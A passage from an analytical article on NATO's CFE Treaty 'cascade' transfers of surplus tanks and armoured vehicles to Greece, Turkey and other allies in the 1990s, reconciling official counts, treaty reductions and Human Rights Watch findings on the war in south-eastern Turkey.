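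The $940 million is hard to interpret because GAO neither explained how the Defense Department valued the weapons nor verified the department's data. For other surplus equipment, the department's rules set the price at 5 to 50 percent of the original cost, depending on condition. GAO found in 1993 that the Army ignored condition and valued all surplus vehicles at 5 to 10 percent.

The department cannot have used the Army's method to value the treaty transfers. The $940 million averages about $435,000 per weapon, including the personnel carriers. The department had earlier offered Greece 110 M60A1s, an offer later cancelled, and gave their original cost as $353,000 each. At 10 percent of that, each tank would have counted for only about $35,000. M60A3s cost more, but not enough to explain the gap. The $940 million is therefore probably closer to the weapons' price new than to their price used.

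### Why the official counts differ

Governments and auditors published several counts while deliveries were under way. On 20 October 1993, the British government told the House of Lords in a written answer how much Greece and Turkey had received by then from all donors (Hansard 1993). The table compares the British figures with the American ones. "Fiscal 1992–94" covers October 1991 to September 1994.

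| Count | Donors included | Greece: tanks | Greece: ACVs | Greece: artillery | Turkey: tanks | Turkey: ACVs | Turkey: artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, planned, early 1993 | United States | 671 | 150 | 84 | 822 | 250 | 72 |
| GAO, shipped by 19 February 1993 | United States | 492 | 150 | 84 | 577 | 189 | 69 |
| Hansard, received by 20 October 1993 | All | 843 | 150 | 255 | 837 | 550 | 72 |
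| Defense Department, 30 August 1994 | All | 840 | 350 | 255 | 1,017 | 534 | 203 |
| GAO, fiscal 1992–94 | United States | 671 | 150 | 84 | 942 | 250 | 72 |

Most of the differences between the counts come from their timing and from which donors they include. By 19 February 1993, the United States had shipped 1,791 of its planned 2,809 weapons, or 64 percent. The British figures from October include European gifts, but some German deliveries were evidently still to come. The counts of 150 ACVs for Greece and 72 artillery pieces for Turkey match the American deliveries exactly, so they leave out the 200 ACVs and 131 artillery pieces that Germany gave the two countries.

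Deliveries continued after the Americans had finished. *Conventional Arms Report* (1996), which analysed the United Nations register of arms transfers, found that cascading still accounted for much of the recorded trade in 1994. *Conventional Arms Report* (1997) found that it was declining in 1995.

The artillery total grew from 180 pieces in the first plan to 482, apparently because NATO added European artillery later. The original 180 equals the number of M110s that the United States gave away, and the other 302 came from Germany (131) and the Netherlands (171). Over the same period, the total for tanks fell by 128 and the total for ACVs rose by 160. The American tank allocation was 1,993 in early 1993 and 1,994 at the end, so any late cuts in tanks must have come mainly from the European donors.

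Turkey's American tanks increased from 822 to 932 with the addition of 110 M60A1s that the United States had not yet assigned to any country in early 1993. GAO's later figure of 942 is probably a mistake. The same GAO report lists 932 M85 machine guns that Turkey received under a separate programme. Each M60 carries one M85 in its commander's cupola, so 932 guns would exactly match the Defense Department's tank count.

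GAO's breakdown by year is also doubtful. Its 1995 figures for Turkey in fiscal year 1992, which ended on 30 September 1992, are identical to its earlier figures for shipments up to 19 February 1993. Either the United States shipped nothing to Turkey between those dates, or the department misdated the later count.

Some differences remain unexplained. The British government counted three more tanks in Greece and 16 more ACVs in Turkey than the Defense Department did ten months later, although cumulative deliveries should not fall. BASIC's figures are further off. In July 1993 it reported that Greece had received 916 tanks and Turkey 1,057, more than each country's final total. BASIC may have counted allocations from an early version of the plan, which included more tanks, rather than deliveries.

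Except for BASIC's, the discrepancies are small relative to the totals, and none changes the overall distribution. The counts in the table exclude the 700 M60A1s that the United States gave to Egypt, which was not a NATO member.

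## What was destroyed in exchange, and did NATO's total fall?

The six recipients destroyed 2,913 tanks under the treaty, more than the 2,450 they received. But they destroyed less than half as many armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) as they received. NATO's holdings of ground weapons fell by a third between July 1992 and November 1995, and Germany and the United States accounted for four-fifths of the fall. Greece and Turkey finished with fewer tanks than before but considerably more ACVs.

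### What the United States destroyed

The United States destroyed 643 old weapons in addition to those it gave away. Italian contractors cut up 632 M47 tanks at Buccino, in southern Italy, between 28 January and 12 November 1993. Contractors also destroyed seven M47s and four M44 self-propelled howitzers at an American depot in Germersheim, Germany, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

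The M47 dated from the early 1950s, so these tanks were about forty years old. The US Army had long since replaced it in front-line units. The M47's gun could still have destroyed a lorry or a personnel carrier but would have had little effect on the frontal armour of a modern tank.

The United States did not have to destroy these tanks under the treaty, because its transfers covered its whole reduction liability. As GAO (1993) explained, the Defense Department wanted to get rid of them anyway and had hired a contractor by the time the treaty took effect. It then hurried the work because, under an obscure reading of the treaty, the United States would have had to destroy nearly 500 tanks, about a quarter of its original tank liability, by November 1993, no matter how many it gave away. Under this reading, no donor could have used transfers to avoid the first quarter of its reductions.

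The United States and NATO officially held the opposite interpretation, and no other signatory had argued for the stricter one. The department followed the stricter interpretation to keep the American compliance record beyond question.

### What the recipients destroyed

SIPRI (1997), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives each country's reductions up to 1 January 1997. "Owed" in the table is the number of weapons the country had to reduce, including any reductions it took on with the transfers. A few of the reduced weapons may have been made into targets or museum pieces instead of being destroyed, which the treaty also allowed.

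| Recipient | Tanks owed | Tanks reduced | ACVs owed | ACVs reduced | Artillery owed | Artillery reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1,013 | 1,099 | 0 | 449 | 505 | 517 |
| Turkey | 1,060 | 1,060 | 0 | 5 | 122 | 122 |
| Spain | 371 | 481 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 88 |
| Denmark | 146 | 146 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 127 | 127 | 57 | 57 | 17 | 17 |
| Portugal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,717** | **2,913** | **57** | **511** | **731** | **744** |
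| *Received from allies* | | *2,450* | | *1,274* | | *482* |

Altogether, the recipients reduced 4,168 ground weapons and received 4,206, close to one for one, but the ratio varied widely by category.

Norway, for example, had 205 tanks in July 1992, 35 over its treaty ceiling of 170. Germany gave it 92 more, which raised the number it had to destroy to 127, and it destroyed exactly that many.

Most of the other recipients were also above their tank ceilings before the transfers, and together would have had to destroy roughly 600 tanks even if they had received none. They destroyed the remaining 2,300 or so old tanks to make room for 2,450 newer ones.

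Most recipients were so far below their ACV limits that they did not have to destroy any in exchange. Turkey received 534 and destroyed five. Spain and Portugal received 254 between them and destroyed none. Greece reduced 449 ACVs, although it was not required to reduce any.

These figures make it very unlikely that NATO applied a general rule of one weapon destroyed for each one received. The clearest case is Portugal, which had 146 tanks in July 1992 and a ceiling of 300, and took 80 tanks and 154 ACVs without reducing any ground weapons under the treaty. The American lawyers read Article VIII(8) as letting a recipient simply accept weapons up to its ceiling, which describes what happened better than "equivalent reduction liability", the phrase in the inspectors' history.

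SIPRI's totals are not broken down by model. Greece and Turkey probably destroyed mostly M47s and the older M48s, since these were their oldest American tanks.

### Did Greece and Turkey fail to destroy their old tanks?

In July 1993, Block reported in the Independent, citing unnamed British and American defence experts, that Greece and Turkey were apparently not destroying old equipment as the new weapons arrived. He did not say how many weapons the two countries had destroyed. According to the later American history, every NATO state had met its reduction goals by November 1995.

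Both statements can be true if Greece and Turkey were slow to start. Each country had to complete the first quarter of its required reductions by a deadline four months after the article appeared. For tanks, that meant about 253 in Greece and 265 in Turkey. By February 1993, the United States alone had shipped the two countries more than a thousand tanks. That summer, they could have had hundreds of newly arrived tanks and almost all their old ones without breaking the treaty.

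There is some evidence for this explanation. In December 1993, GAO wrote that the recipients of American weapons "will then destroy their older equipment", which suggests that much of the destruction was still to come. But GAO was describing the programme in general and did not report how much Greece or Turkey had already destroyed. Settling the question would require monthly figures for the two countries' reductions.

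Greece's own figures fit the later finding well. It had 1,971 tanks in July 1992, received 840 and reduced 1,099, which should have left 1,712. In November 1995 it declared 1,735, only 23 more. If Greece had kept most of its old tanks, it would have had to hide about a thousand of them from inspectors.

According to GAO, almost all the inspectors came from the eastern group because NATO members had agreed not to inspect one another. In the first four months, the former Warsaw Pact states carried out 188 inspections, only half the number they were entitled to, and Russia made 105 of them. By mid-July 1993, eastern inspectors had made about 60 visits to watch NATO countries reduce weapons.

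Verification improved later. According to SIPRI, Greece had received 68 inspections of all kinds by March 1996, and Turkey 72. SIPRI's account of the reductions left unfinished after the deadline concerns Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and the Caucasian states, and includes no complaint against Greece or Turkey.

The experts may also have had a stricter rule in mind than the treaty's. Block wrote that the two countries were supposed to destroy old weapons when new ones arrived. Turkey never met that standard for ACVs, since it destroyed only five, although the treaty did not require it to destroy any.

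### How Greek, Turkish and NATO holdings changed

The next table compares declared holdings in the treaty area with the national ceilings. The July 1992 figures come from taking the November 1995 holdings and adding back the net changes in the Federation of American Scientists history. The January 1997 figures are SIPRI's. "NATO" here means the sixteen members that signed the treaty, without Poland, Hungary or the Czech Republic.

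| | July 1992 | November 1995 | January 1997 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece: tanks | 1,971 | 1,735 | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Greece: ACVs | 1,432 | 2,324 | 2,325 | 2,534 |
| Greece: artillery | 1,975 | 1,878 | 1,878 | 1,878 |
| Turkey: tanks | 3,008 | 2,608 | 2,563 | 2,795 |
| Turkey: ACVs | 2,059 | 2,450 | 2,424 | 3,120 |
| Turkey: artillery | 3,107 | 3,125 | 2,843 | 3,523 |
| NATO: tanks | 24,097 | 14,156 | 14,101 | 19,142 |
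| NATO: ACVs | 33,827 | 22,585 | 21,464 | 29,822 |
| NATO: artillery | 19,839 | 14,869 | 14,010 | 18,286 |

Between July 1992 and November 1995, Greece's tank holdings fell by 12 percent and Turkey's by 13 percent, while Greece's ACV holdings rose by 62 percent and Turkey's by 19 percent. Greece received only 350 ACVs under the NATO plan and destroyed more than that, so it must have obtained roughly a thousand others by purchase or as separate gifts.

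Tank holdings fell much faster in the rest of NATO than in Greece and Turkey, dropping by almost half, from 19,118 to 9,813. Greece and Turkey together had 21 percent of NATO's tanks in the treaty area in 1992 and 31 percent in 1995, even though both had fewer tanks than before.

Turkey's tank figures are less consistent than Greece's. Turkey had 3,008 tanks in July 1992, received 1,017 and reduced 1,060, which would have left 2,965, but it declared 2,608, or 357 fewer. Some of the donated tanks might already have been in the July 1992 figure, in which case this calculation counts them twice. But Turkey reduced exactly the number it owed, which should have brought it down to its ceiling of 2,795, and it still declared 187 fewer than that.

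Between 187 and 357 tanks therefore seem either to have left the Turkish count without a treaty reduction or never to have entered it. Turkey could have retired them or stationed them in the south-east, outside the treaty area. BASIC's count of 3,928 Turkish tanks at the start of the transfers is 920 higher than the treaty figure for July 1992, probably because BASIC included tanks in the south-east. If so, almost a quarter of the Turkish tank force was already outside the treaty's limits.

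By 1999, the usual NATO totals included three new members. Arms Control Association's *Endgame* gives holdings on 1 January 1999 of 16,540 tanks, 25,185 ACVs and 16,403 artillery pieces, with Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic included. Compared with the 1997 figures in the table, these look like increases. Adding the three countries' own holdings to the 1997 totals gives a fair comparison:

| NATO with the three new members | January 1997 | January 1999 | Sum of 1990 ceilings |
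|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 17,579 | 16,540 | 22,664 |
| ACVs | 25,573 | 25,185 | 35,039 |
| Artillery | 17,198 | 16,403 | 21,503 |

The nineteen countries had about 1,000 fewer tanks in 1999 than the same nineteen had two years earlier.

### How much of the fall did the treaty cause?

NATO's ground weapons fell by 26,153 between July 1992 and November 1995. The treaty directly required about half of this reduction, somewhat more or less depending on how it is counted.

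One method is to compare NATO's total holdings with the sum of its national ceilings. In July 1992 the holdings exceeded that sum by about 10,500 ground weapons, or 40 percent of the number by which they later fell. The other method is to add up each member's reduction liability, which gives 14,846, or 57 percent of the fall. This figure is higher because it does not subtract the room some members had below their ceilings from the excess held by others. Germany had to make 8,446 of these reductions, largely because it had inherited the East German army's equipment.

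Governments made the remaining cuts for their own reasons. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the large American withdrawals resulted from the Gulf War and the shrinking of US forces after the Cold War, and the treaty should not be credited with all the cuts in Europe. Some American tanks had left before the July 1992 count. The United States had 5,904 tanks in the treaty area at signature and 5,163 when the treaty took effect.

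From then until November 1995, the number of US tanks in the treaty area fell by another 3,909. Of these, 1,994 were transferred to allies and 639 were destroyed. The other 1,276 presumably returned to the United States or went to other theatres. This left the United States with 1,254 tanks in the area, less than a third of its ceiling, and by 1999 it had 846.

Several smaller cuts were also voluntary. Canada was not required to make any reductions, but withdrew all 76 of its tanks and 136 of its ACVs, which was all it had. Britain was required to cut 183 tanks, but reduced its holdings by 497. Norway was required to cut 17 artillery pieces, but cut 298. Across both groups, states made more than 17,955 voluntary reductions or conversions below the treaty's limits between 1992 and 2008, according to Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

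The effect of the transfers on NATO's total depended on how much the recipients destroyed. The recipients' tank reductions came close to replacing those the donors had avoided, but their ACV reductions did not. The United States had a reduction liability of 375 ACVs and destroyed none, while the recipients of its 636 surplus vehicles were required to make only 57 ACV reductions, all in Norway.

### Fewer tanks, but newer ones

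Greece and Turkey had fewer tanks in the treaty area after the transfers, but the counts do not show that either country's tank force was weaker. The 840 tanks Greece received equalled 48 percent of its fleet in November 1995. Those Turkey received equalled 39 percent of its fleet, though some of them may have been outside the area.

Whether Greece and Turkey gained from the exchange depends on how much better the newer tanks were. Greece reduced 1,099 old tanks and received 840 newer ones, so it gained if each newer tank was worth at least 1.3 old ones. Turkey reduced 1,060 and received 1,017, so its newer tanks needed to be only about 4 percent better.

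An M60A3 was almost certainly worth more than 1.3 M47s, but this is less clear for an M60A1 that replaced a rebuilt M48. If many of the old tanks no longer ran, Greece and Turkey gave up very little by destroying them. If the replacements lacked trained crews or spare parts, the two armies gained less than one would expect from the models alone. The treaty's data exchanges did not cover whether weapons worked.

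## Did the transfers put weapons into disputes and wars?

Greece and Turkey, which received most of the weapons, were in dispute with each other but did not go to war. Turkey was also fighting Kurdish insurgents in its south-east, where its forces used tanks and armoured vehicles against towns and villages. The main investigation of those attacks did not trace any of the vehicles to NATO's plan, though some of the personnel carriers may well have come from it.

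### Greece, Turkey and the wars in Yugoslavia

Deliveries began in August 1992, a few months after war broke out in Bosnia. In July 1993, Block reported that analysts feared the fighting would spread to Macedonia or Kosovo and lead to war between Greece and Turkey. The two countries had argued over the Aegean Sea for decades.

BASIC, the think-tank that supplied Block's figures, calculated that Greece had added 916 tanks to its original 1,879, an increase of 48.7 percent, and that Turkey had added 1,057 to its 3,928, an increase of nearly 27 percent. BASIC warned that the Yugoslav conflict might engulf neighbouring countries and that NATO "may be contributing to this". BASIC and other groups asked Western governments to review the programme. Block thought the transfers contradicted those governments' promise, made after the 1991 Gulf War, not to put arms into areas of tension.

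Malcolm Rifkind, the British defence secretary, rejected the argument in a letter to BASIC's director, Daniel Plesch. He did not see the events in Yugoslavia as "a reason to change the rationale of the programme". But BASIC objected more to the destination and timing of the tank transfers than to the programme's rationale.

BASIC's percentages count the weapons added without subtracting those destroyed. They overstate the lasting increase, since both countries ended up with fewer tanks in the treaty area. But in the summer of 1993 both probably still had most of their old tanks, so the percentages may have been a fair guide to what the two armies had at the time. That temporary surplus coincided with the war in Bosnia, and BASIC's concern about it was reasonable.

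The transfers are harder to describe as an arms race. In an arms race, each side adds weapons because the other does, but Greece and Turkey were both supplied by their allies at the same time, and American law directed the president to preserve the balance between them. Greece gained slightly on Turkey in tanks but remained far behind. In the treaty area, it had 66 tanks for every 100 Turkish ones in July 1992 and 67 in November 1995. BASIC's figures, which probably include tanks in south-eastern Turkey, show a larger rise, from 48 to 56, if neither country destroyed any tanks.

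The Greek and Turkish armies both ended up with better tanks, which could have made a war between them more destructive. Tanks would have mattered mainly on the land border in Thrace. Ships and aircraft would have been more important in a fight over the Aegean, and Block noted that both countries were modernising those through other programmes.

### The war in south-eastern Turkey

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984, at first for an independent Kurdish zone. By mid-1995 the war had killed over 19,000 people, according to Turkey's interior minister. A Turkish human rights expert estimated that some two million had lost their homes. In 1992 Turkish forces began burning large numbers of villages to deny the guerrillas food and shelter. The PKK also killed civilians, including teachers and the families of Kurds who served in state-backed militias.

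The fullest account of the weapons involved is Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Transfers and Violations of the Laws of War in Turkey* (1995). Its researchers spent 28 days in the field in June and July 1995, mostly in western Turkey, where many villagers had fled, with a shorter visit to northern Iraq. They interviewed more than a hundred people, over fifty of whom had witnessed relevant incidents, and wrote up 29 cases from March 1992 to April 1995. They kept the witnesses anonymous and asked some to identify weapons from photographs.

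Former Turkish soldiers provided the evidence in two of the 29 cases and could name the equipment their units had used. Most other witnesses were villagers who had seen "helicopters" or "armoured vehicles" while running or hiding. In those cases the researchers often inferred the supplier from what Turkey owned. This method is strong for helicopters, because the United States had supplied nearly all of them, but weaker for tanks, because an M60 from NATO's plan looks the same as one that Turkey obtained earlier.

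The organisation also wrote to the Turkish ambassador in Washington with 22 questions, 12 of them about specific allegations. By the end of October 1995 it had received only a letter setting out Turkey's legal view of the conflict.

### Which weapons did the witnesses identify?

Witnesses described helicopters in 23 of the 29 cases and tanks in only four. All four places lie outside the treaty area.

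| Place and date | What happened | Tank model | Could the tanks have come from NATO's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şırnak, August 1992 | Troops shelled the town for much of three days; 22 civilians died | M48s and M60s, named by a former conscript | Unlikely, because deliveries had only just begun |
| Ekinyolu, March 1993 | Shellfire destroyed 18 homes | None; the researchers' list of weapons has only artillery or mortars | Possible |
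| Zengök, October 1993 | Troops shelled a village they had already burned | "Most probably" M48s or M60s, inferred from what Turkey owned | Possible |
| Katran, summer 1994 | About five tanks and a police post fired on the village; three people died | None | Possible |

The Şırnak case has the strongest eyewitness account, but its timing fits the transfers least well. A former conscript stationed at the base that fired on the town said that M60s drove into the town on the second day of the attack and stayed there. The attack began on 18 August, the same month as NATO's first deliveries. If the M60s came from NATO's transfers, Turkey had about two weeks to unload them, issue them to a unit and move them to the Iraqi border. They were more likely tanks that Turkey already had.

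The same soldier saw troops ride into Şırnak on M113 personnel carriers, a few of which could have been transferred under the plan. Italy gave Turkey 97 ACVs under it, and SIPRI, cited by Human Rights Watch, records a transfer of a hundred Italian M113s in 1991. But the M113 was the Turkish army's standard carrier, and nothing links the ones in Şırnak to Italy.

None of the 29 cases identifies an M110 howitzer, the only kind of artillery the United States gave Turkey under the plan. The guns in Şırnak were 105-millimetre weapons, much smaller than the M110.

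Human Rights Watch inferred the link between the deliveries and the abuses. It wrote that Turkey had apparently received 1,509 M60s, 147 M110s and 489 M113s in 1992 and 1993, and said it believed Turkish forces had used these "or similar systems" in violations of the laws of war. The figures combine treaty transfers with ordinary surplus gifts.

The 1995 study's figures may also count some weapons twice. The General Accounting Office reported that the United States had shipped Turkey 577 tanks by February 1993, and the Defense Department's final total of 932 already includes those tanks. Adding the two numbers gives 1,509, the study's tank figure. Adding the corresponding numbers for other weapons gives 439 M113s and 141 M110s, each of which differs from the study's figure by one digit. If the error arose this way, the tank figure is too high by 577.

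### How much did the exclusion of the south-east matter?

Human Rights Watch called the CFE Treaty a "tremendous boon" to Turkey's security forces. The organization described the transfers, known as cascading, as "a major arms bonanza" for the war against the PKK, because south-eastern Turkey lay outside the treaty area.

The exclusion benefited Turkey because neither its treaty ceiling nor foreign inspections covered the south-east. Newer tanks arriving in western Turkey could also have freed older ones for the war. Some of the tanks missing from Turkey's 1995 declaration may have gone there.

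But Turkey was not short of tanks for its war with the PKK. It had about 3,000 in the treaty area before the deliveries began, and apparently about 900 more outside it. The PKK had no tanks, and one brigade's guns were enough to wreck Şırnak. Human Rights Watch itself noted that the fighting did not involve "widespread use of main battle tanks".

A ceiling covering the whole country would have limited the number of Turkish tanks. By BASIC's count, Turkey would have had to remove more than 1,100 to get down to 2,795, although its negotiators would presumably have asked for a higher ceiling. But the treaty did not regulate what a government did with the tanks it was allowed to keep, so the exclusion affected the counting and inspection of weapons more than Turkey's ability to use them against villages.

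If the plan contributed directly to the war, it probably did so through armoured personnel carriers rather than tanks. Human Rights Watch found that, among ground vehicles, personnel carriers and armoured cars were most often involved in abuses, because they carried troops to the villages. Turkey received 534 armoured combat vehicles under the plan and destroyed only five, which increased its 1992 total in the treaty area by as much as a quarter. However, apart from the conscript in Şırnak, no witness in the 29 cases identified an M113.

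### The governments' case

American officials defended military aid to Turkey mainly on strategic grounds. In June 1995 General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked Congress not to cut the aid over human rights, writing that Turkey "occupies the new front line in the post-Cold War era". Turkey also hosted the American and allied aircraft that protected Iraqi Kurds from Saddam Hussein's air force. Officials feared that if they tied arms supplies to Turkey's conduct, Turkey would buy elsewhere and drift away from the United States.

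In 1993 Turkey began sorting possible arms suppliers into red, yellow and green lists according to whether they criticised its human rights record or attached conditions to their arms. It put the Netherlands on the red list in April 1995, after the Dutch allowed a self-declared Kurdish parliament in exile to meet in The Hague, but took it off again in June, so its threats did not always last. Turkey was also buying from Russia and Pakistan.

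The United States sometimes considered how Turkey might use a weapon. The State Department held up sales of a grenade-launching machine gun, cluster bombs and a long-range missile over human rights concerns. An American colonel in Ankara who was helping Turkey buy arms told the researchers that M60 tanks were less likely to be misused, and advised them to "stick to small arms and helicopters". He had an interest in the sales, but the 29 cases largely support his claim.

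In June 1995 the State Department acknowledged to Congress that Turkey had used American equipment in operations "during which human rights abuses have occurred". It had interviewed ten witnesses and gave only three specific examples. American embassy staff had not travelled to Turkey's south-east between May 1993 and May 1994, when the village burnings were at their worst.

In October 1993, Lord Kennet asked the British government what limits applied to the transfer of offensive weapons to Greece and Turkey. Baroness Chalker replied for the government that the transfers had to fit within the treaty's limits on holdings, according to Hansard. This was a fair answer for Greece and most of Turkey, but it left out the war against the PKK, because the limits did not cover the region where Turkey was fighting.

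### Germany's embargoes and the East German weapons

Germany attached a condition that the United States did not: Turkey was not to use German weapons against the Kurds. It suspended arms supplies three times during the war, according to Human Rights Watch:

- In 1992 it imposed an embargo in response to Turkish attacks on Kurds and lifted it three months later.
- In April 1994 it stopped sales while it investigated reports that Turkey was using German-supplied BTR-60s, Soviet-designed armoured personnel carriers, in the south-east. It resumed them after Turkey said the vehicles had come from Russia.
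- In March 1995 it froze sales after Turkish troops entered northern Iraq. At the end of September it lifted the freeze and released $110 million towards two frigates for the Turkish navy.

The 1994 dispute concerned weapons that Germany had inherited from East Germany and supplied outside NATO's plan. SIPRI recorded a Turkish order for 300 BTR-60s. These counted as ACVs under the treaty, but the 187 ACVs that Germany gave Turkey under the plan were M113s. A defence trade journal reported that Germany had also sent Turkey about 250,000 East German Kalashnikovs, 5,000 machine guns and 100 million rounds of ammunition.

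The word "cascade" can add to the confusion. A 1999 Human Rights Watch briefing paper used "arms cascade" to mean cheap sales of old weapons by former Warsaw Pact countries, especially to Africa. Germany disposed of 500 East German tanks, 1,400 ACVs and 400 artillery pieces between 1992 and 1995, and Turkey was among the buyers. These figures don't measure how many weapons moved under NATO's plan.

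There is more evidence linking the East German equipment to abuses than the cascaded weapons. Two witnesses said soldiers came to the village of Diravut in January 1994 in trucks and BTR armored personnel carriers and burned its last 150 houses. Human Rights Watch thought the Kalashnikovs carried by militiamen who attacked the village of Kutlu that April had probably come from East German stocks.

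Turkey's claim that the BTR-60s came from Russia is doubtful. Turkey reported receiving 115 BTR-60s and BTR-80s from Russia, but Human Rights Watch wrote that the Jandarma, Turkey's rural police force, had at least 300 BTR-60s and 110 BTR-80s. The 300 equals the German order and the 110 nearly equals the Russian delivery, which suggests that most of the BTR-60s came from Germany. However, Human Rights Watch also wrote that most of the BTRs had gone to the army, so its account is not fully consistent.

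In 1992 the German aid organisation Medico International investigated the use of German weapons in Turkey. According to Human Rights Watch, Medico reported that East German Leopard tanks and BTR armoured personnel carriers had been used in clearing Kurdish villages. Leopards were West German tanks, so that description is partly wrong. Turkey received the plan's 85 Leopards in 1993, so any that Medico learned of in 1992 must have come from an earlier delivery.

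The embargoes seem to have had little effect on the plan. The 85 Leopards and 187 M113s arrived after the first embargo had ended. Germany's 131 artillery pieces appear in neither the British count of October 1993 nor Turkey's reported imports from Germany for that year, but the Defense Department listed them in August 1994. They probably arrived in 1994, so the embargo that April can at most have delayed them. The deliveries were over before the 1995 freeze.

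### What would Turkey have received anyway?

Turkey would probably have received some of the American tanks without the treaty. It was already eligible for ordinary American surplus, and American officers in Ankara were still trying to sell it M60s in 1995. The treaty gave donors a reason to hand over many more at once, and NATO's fund paid for shipping. Cascading probably made the deliveries larger, faster and cheaper.

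The treaty transfers were a small part of what Turkey was acquiring. The Defense Department valued the American ones at $567 million, which is probably too high, and even that is less than a quarter of the $2.4 billion in American arms that Human Rights Watch reported as delivered to Turkey over three years of the war.

Turkey could have fought much the same war if NATO had cancelled the plan in 1992, because most of the weapons central to the abuses came from elsewhere. The plan included no aircraft, helicopters or small arms. Turkey signed a $1.1 billion contract for 95 Black Hawk transport helicopters in January 1993 and built its own F-16s with an American company. In March 1994, two Turkish jets bombed the village of Kuşkonar and killed 24 people. The special forces that witnesses blamed for the worst abuses used M16 rifles and British-supplied armoured cars, and the Jandarma had no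 tanks or heavy artillery.

That judgement depends on incomplete evidence. Turkey kept independent investigators out of the war zone, and the donor governments did not publish where the weapons went. A list of serial numbers, together with photographs from the south-east, could have shown whether a particular M60 or M113 was transferred under the plan.

### Surplus weapons after the treaty

NATO's members have suspended the treaty, so an ally can now accept surplus tanks without notifying Russia or destroying anything in exchange. Donors also have one less reason to give tanks away, because the treaty no longer obliges them to get rid of their surplus.

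Greece may be the first of the old recipients to test this on a large scale. In late 2025 the Greek outlet Pentapostagma reported that the United States had offered surplus equipment to several allies. Greece was considering Abrams tanks, Bradley infantry fighting vehicles, Paladin howitzers and Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, according to Army Recognition's *Greece considers U.S.-made Abrams tanks and Paladin self-propelled howitzers under EDA program* (2025).

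The offer remains unconfirmed. Polskie Radio's *US weighs releasing surplus tanks, helicopters to allies* (2025) relies on the same Greek outlet and treats its story as awaiting confirmation. Neither article cites a statement from the American or Greek government or gives the number of tanks. The lack of a public notice would not disprove the story because, according to Army Recognition, the American listings cover transfers already notified to Congress and leave out preliminary talks.

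The reported terms are less generous than those of the 1990s. Under the ordinary American surplus programme, Greece would pay for packing, transport and repairs, and might also pay a reduced price for the equipment. Army Recognition expects any Abrams tanks to replace Greece's ageing Leopard 1A5s or to fill second-line units. It also reports that Greek planners are giving priority to forces in the Aegean and along the border.

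In 1995 Greece was at its tank ceiling, so it would have had to destroy one tank for each new one it kept in service. Today it could store the Leopards, sell them or keep them in service alongside the Abrams.

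## Did the transfers evade the purpose of the treaty?

The transfers followed the treaty's rules and did not defeat its main military aims, which were to set equal limits for the two groups and end the capability for surprise attack. But they let NATO keep newer weapons that it would otherwise have had to destroy. People who had hoped the treaty would make armies weaker as well as smaller had reason to be disappointed.

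### Who objected, and to what?

The best-documented critics objected to where the weapons went. In 1993 Block reported fears that NATO was turning the Balkans into a "dumping ground for arms". He called the programme a "largely overlooked by-product" of the treaty, but neither he nor BASIC, whose warning he quoted, accused NATO of evading the treaty in that article. Lord Kennet did not do so either in his question in the House of Lords that October, recorded in Hansard. Human Rights Watch's complaint in 1995 concerned the war against the PKK.

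On the eastern side, Bulgaria ratified the treaty in September 1991 despite misgivings about how it would affect the balance with Turkey, according to the part of the Senate committee's report on the Federation of American Scientists website. The same part lists eleven major disputes from the negotiations, and transfers within a group are not among them. This suggests that Moscow did not strongly contest the rule, but it doesn't show what Soviet or Russian officials thought once deliveries began.

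Some of the strongest support for the charge that the transfers evaded the treaty's purpose comes from the treaty's supporters. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that the treaty "imposes no real constraints on the United States", and gave this as a reason to ratify it even though the Soviet Union was breaking up.

The charge of evasion combines three claims: that modern weapons escaped destruction, that NATO grew stronger under a treaty meant to reduce its forces, and that the cuts fell on obsolete weapons. All three are at least partly true, but some of these outcomes conflicted with the treaty's aims more than others.

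### Did modern weapons escape destruction?

Some of the transfers did evade the treaty's purpose, though fewer than the totals suggest. The United States had to cut 1,898 tanks. Without transfers, it would presumably have scrapped the 639 old M47s that it destroyed anyway, plus about 1,260 M60s. Those M60s would probably have included all 680 or so of the older M60A1s in the plan and nearly 600 of the better M60A3s. The other 735 M60s it gave away exceeded the required cut, so it could have shipped them home instead.

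Saving these tanks from destruction was somewhat inconsistent with NATO's position in the negotiations. Western governments had insisted that surplus weapons be destroyed, while the eastern side wanted to convert as many as possible to civilian use.

The treaty's stated aims concern numbers. In the preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, the parties committed themselves to no more than 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles (ACVs) and 40,000 artillery pieces between them. They did not specify which weapons to eliminate. Keeping an M60 tank in Greece was therefore compatible with the treaty as long as the totals stayed within the limits. The recipients destroyed more tanks than they received but far fewer ACVs, and NATO still finished well below its limit for both.

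### Did NATO grow stronger?

General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate committee that the treaty would vastly improve NATO's military position. Most of the improvement came from Soviet cuts, which would reduce the Soviet Union's treaty-limited equipment in the area from about twice NATO's to about 0.7 times NATO's. The committee wrote openly of "codifying NATO superiority over Soviet forces".

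That is hard to reconcile with the "secure and stable balance" in the preamble. However, the negotiators had designed equal limits for two alliances, and one of them then dissolved, so the Soviet Union would have been outnumbered even if NATO had transferred no tanks.

The transfers added to NATO's advantage in quality by raising the average standard of the tanks it kept, although they gave the alliance no tanks that it did not already have. The 2,450 transferred tanks equalled about 17 percent of NATO's tank holdings in November 1995. The recipients could also have improved their armies by buying new tanks and scrapping old ones, since the treaty did not restrict modernisation.

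The transfers probably made a surprise attack in central Europe slightly harder. According to the Senate report on the Federation of American Scientists website, the plan moved weapons out of Central Europe to the outer parts of the treaty area and the flanks. A tank in Portugal is much less useful for a sudden advance into Poland than one in Germany. The transfers were less reassuring for Bulgaria, which borders both Greece and Turkey. The flank limits kept the number of tanks there from growing but did not stop the two armies from replacing M47s with M60s.

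### Did the cuts fall on obsolete weapons?

NATO mainly cut old or unwanted weapons, as the treaty's definitions encouraged. The eastern states were equally free to scrap their oldest equipment first.

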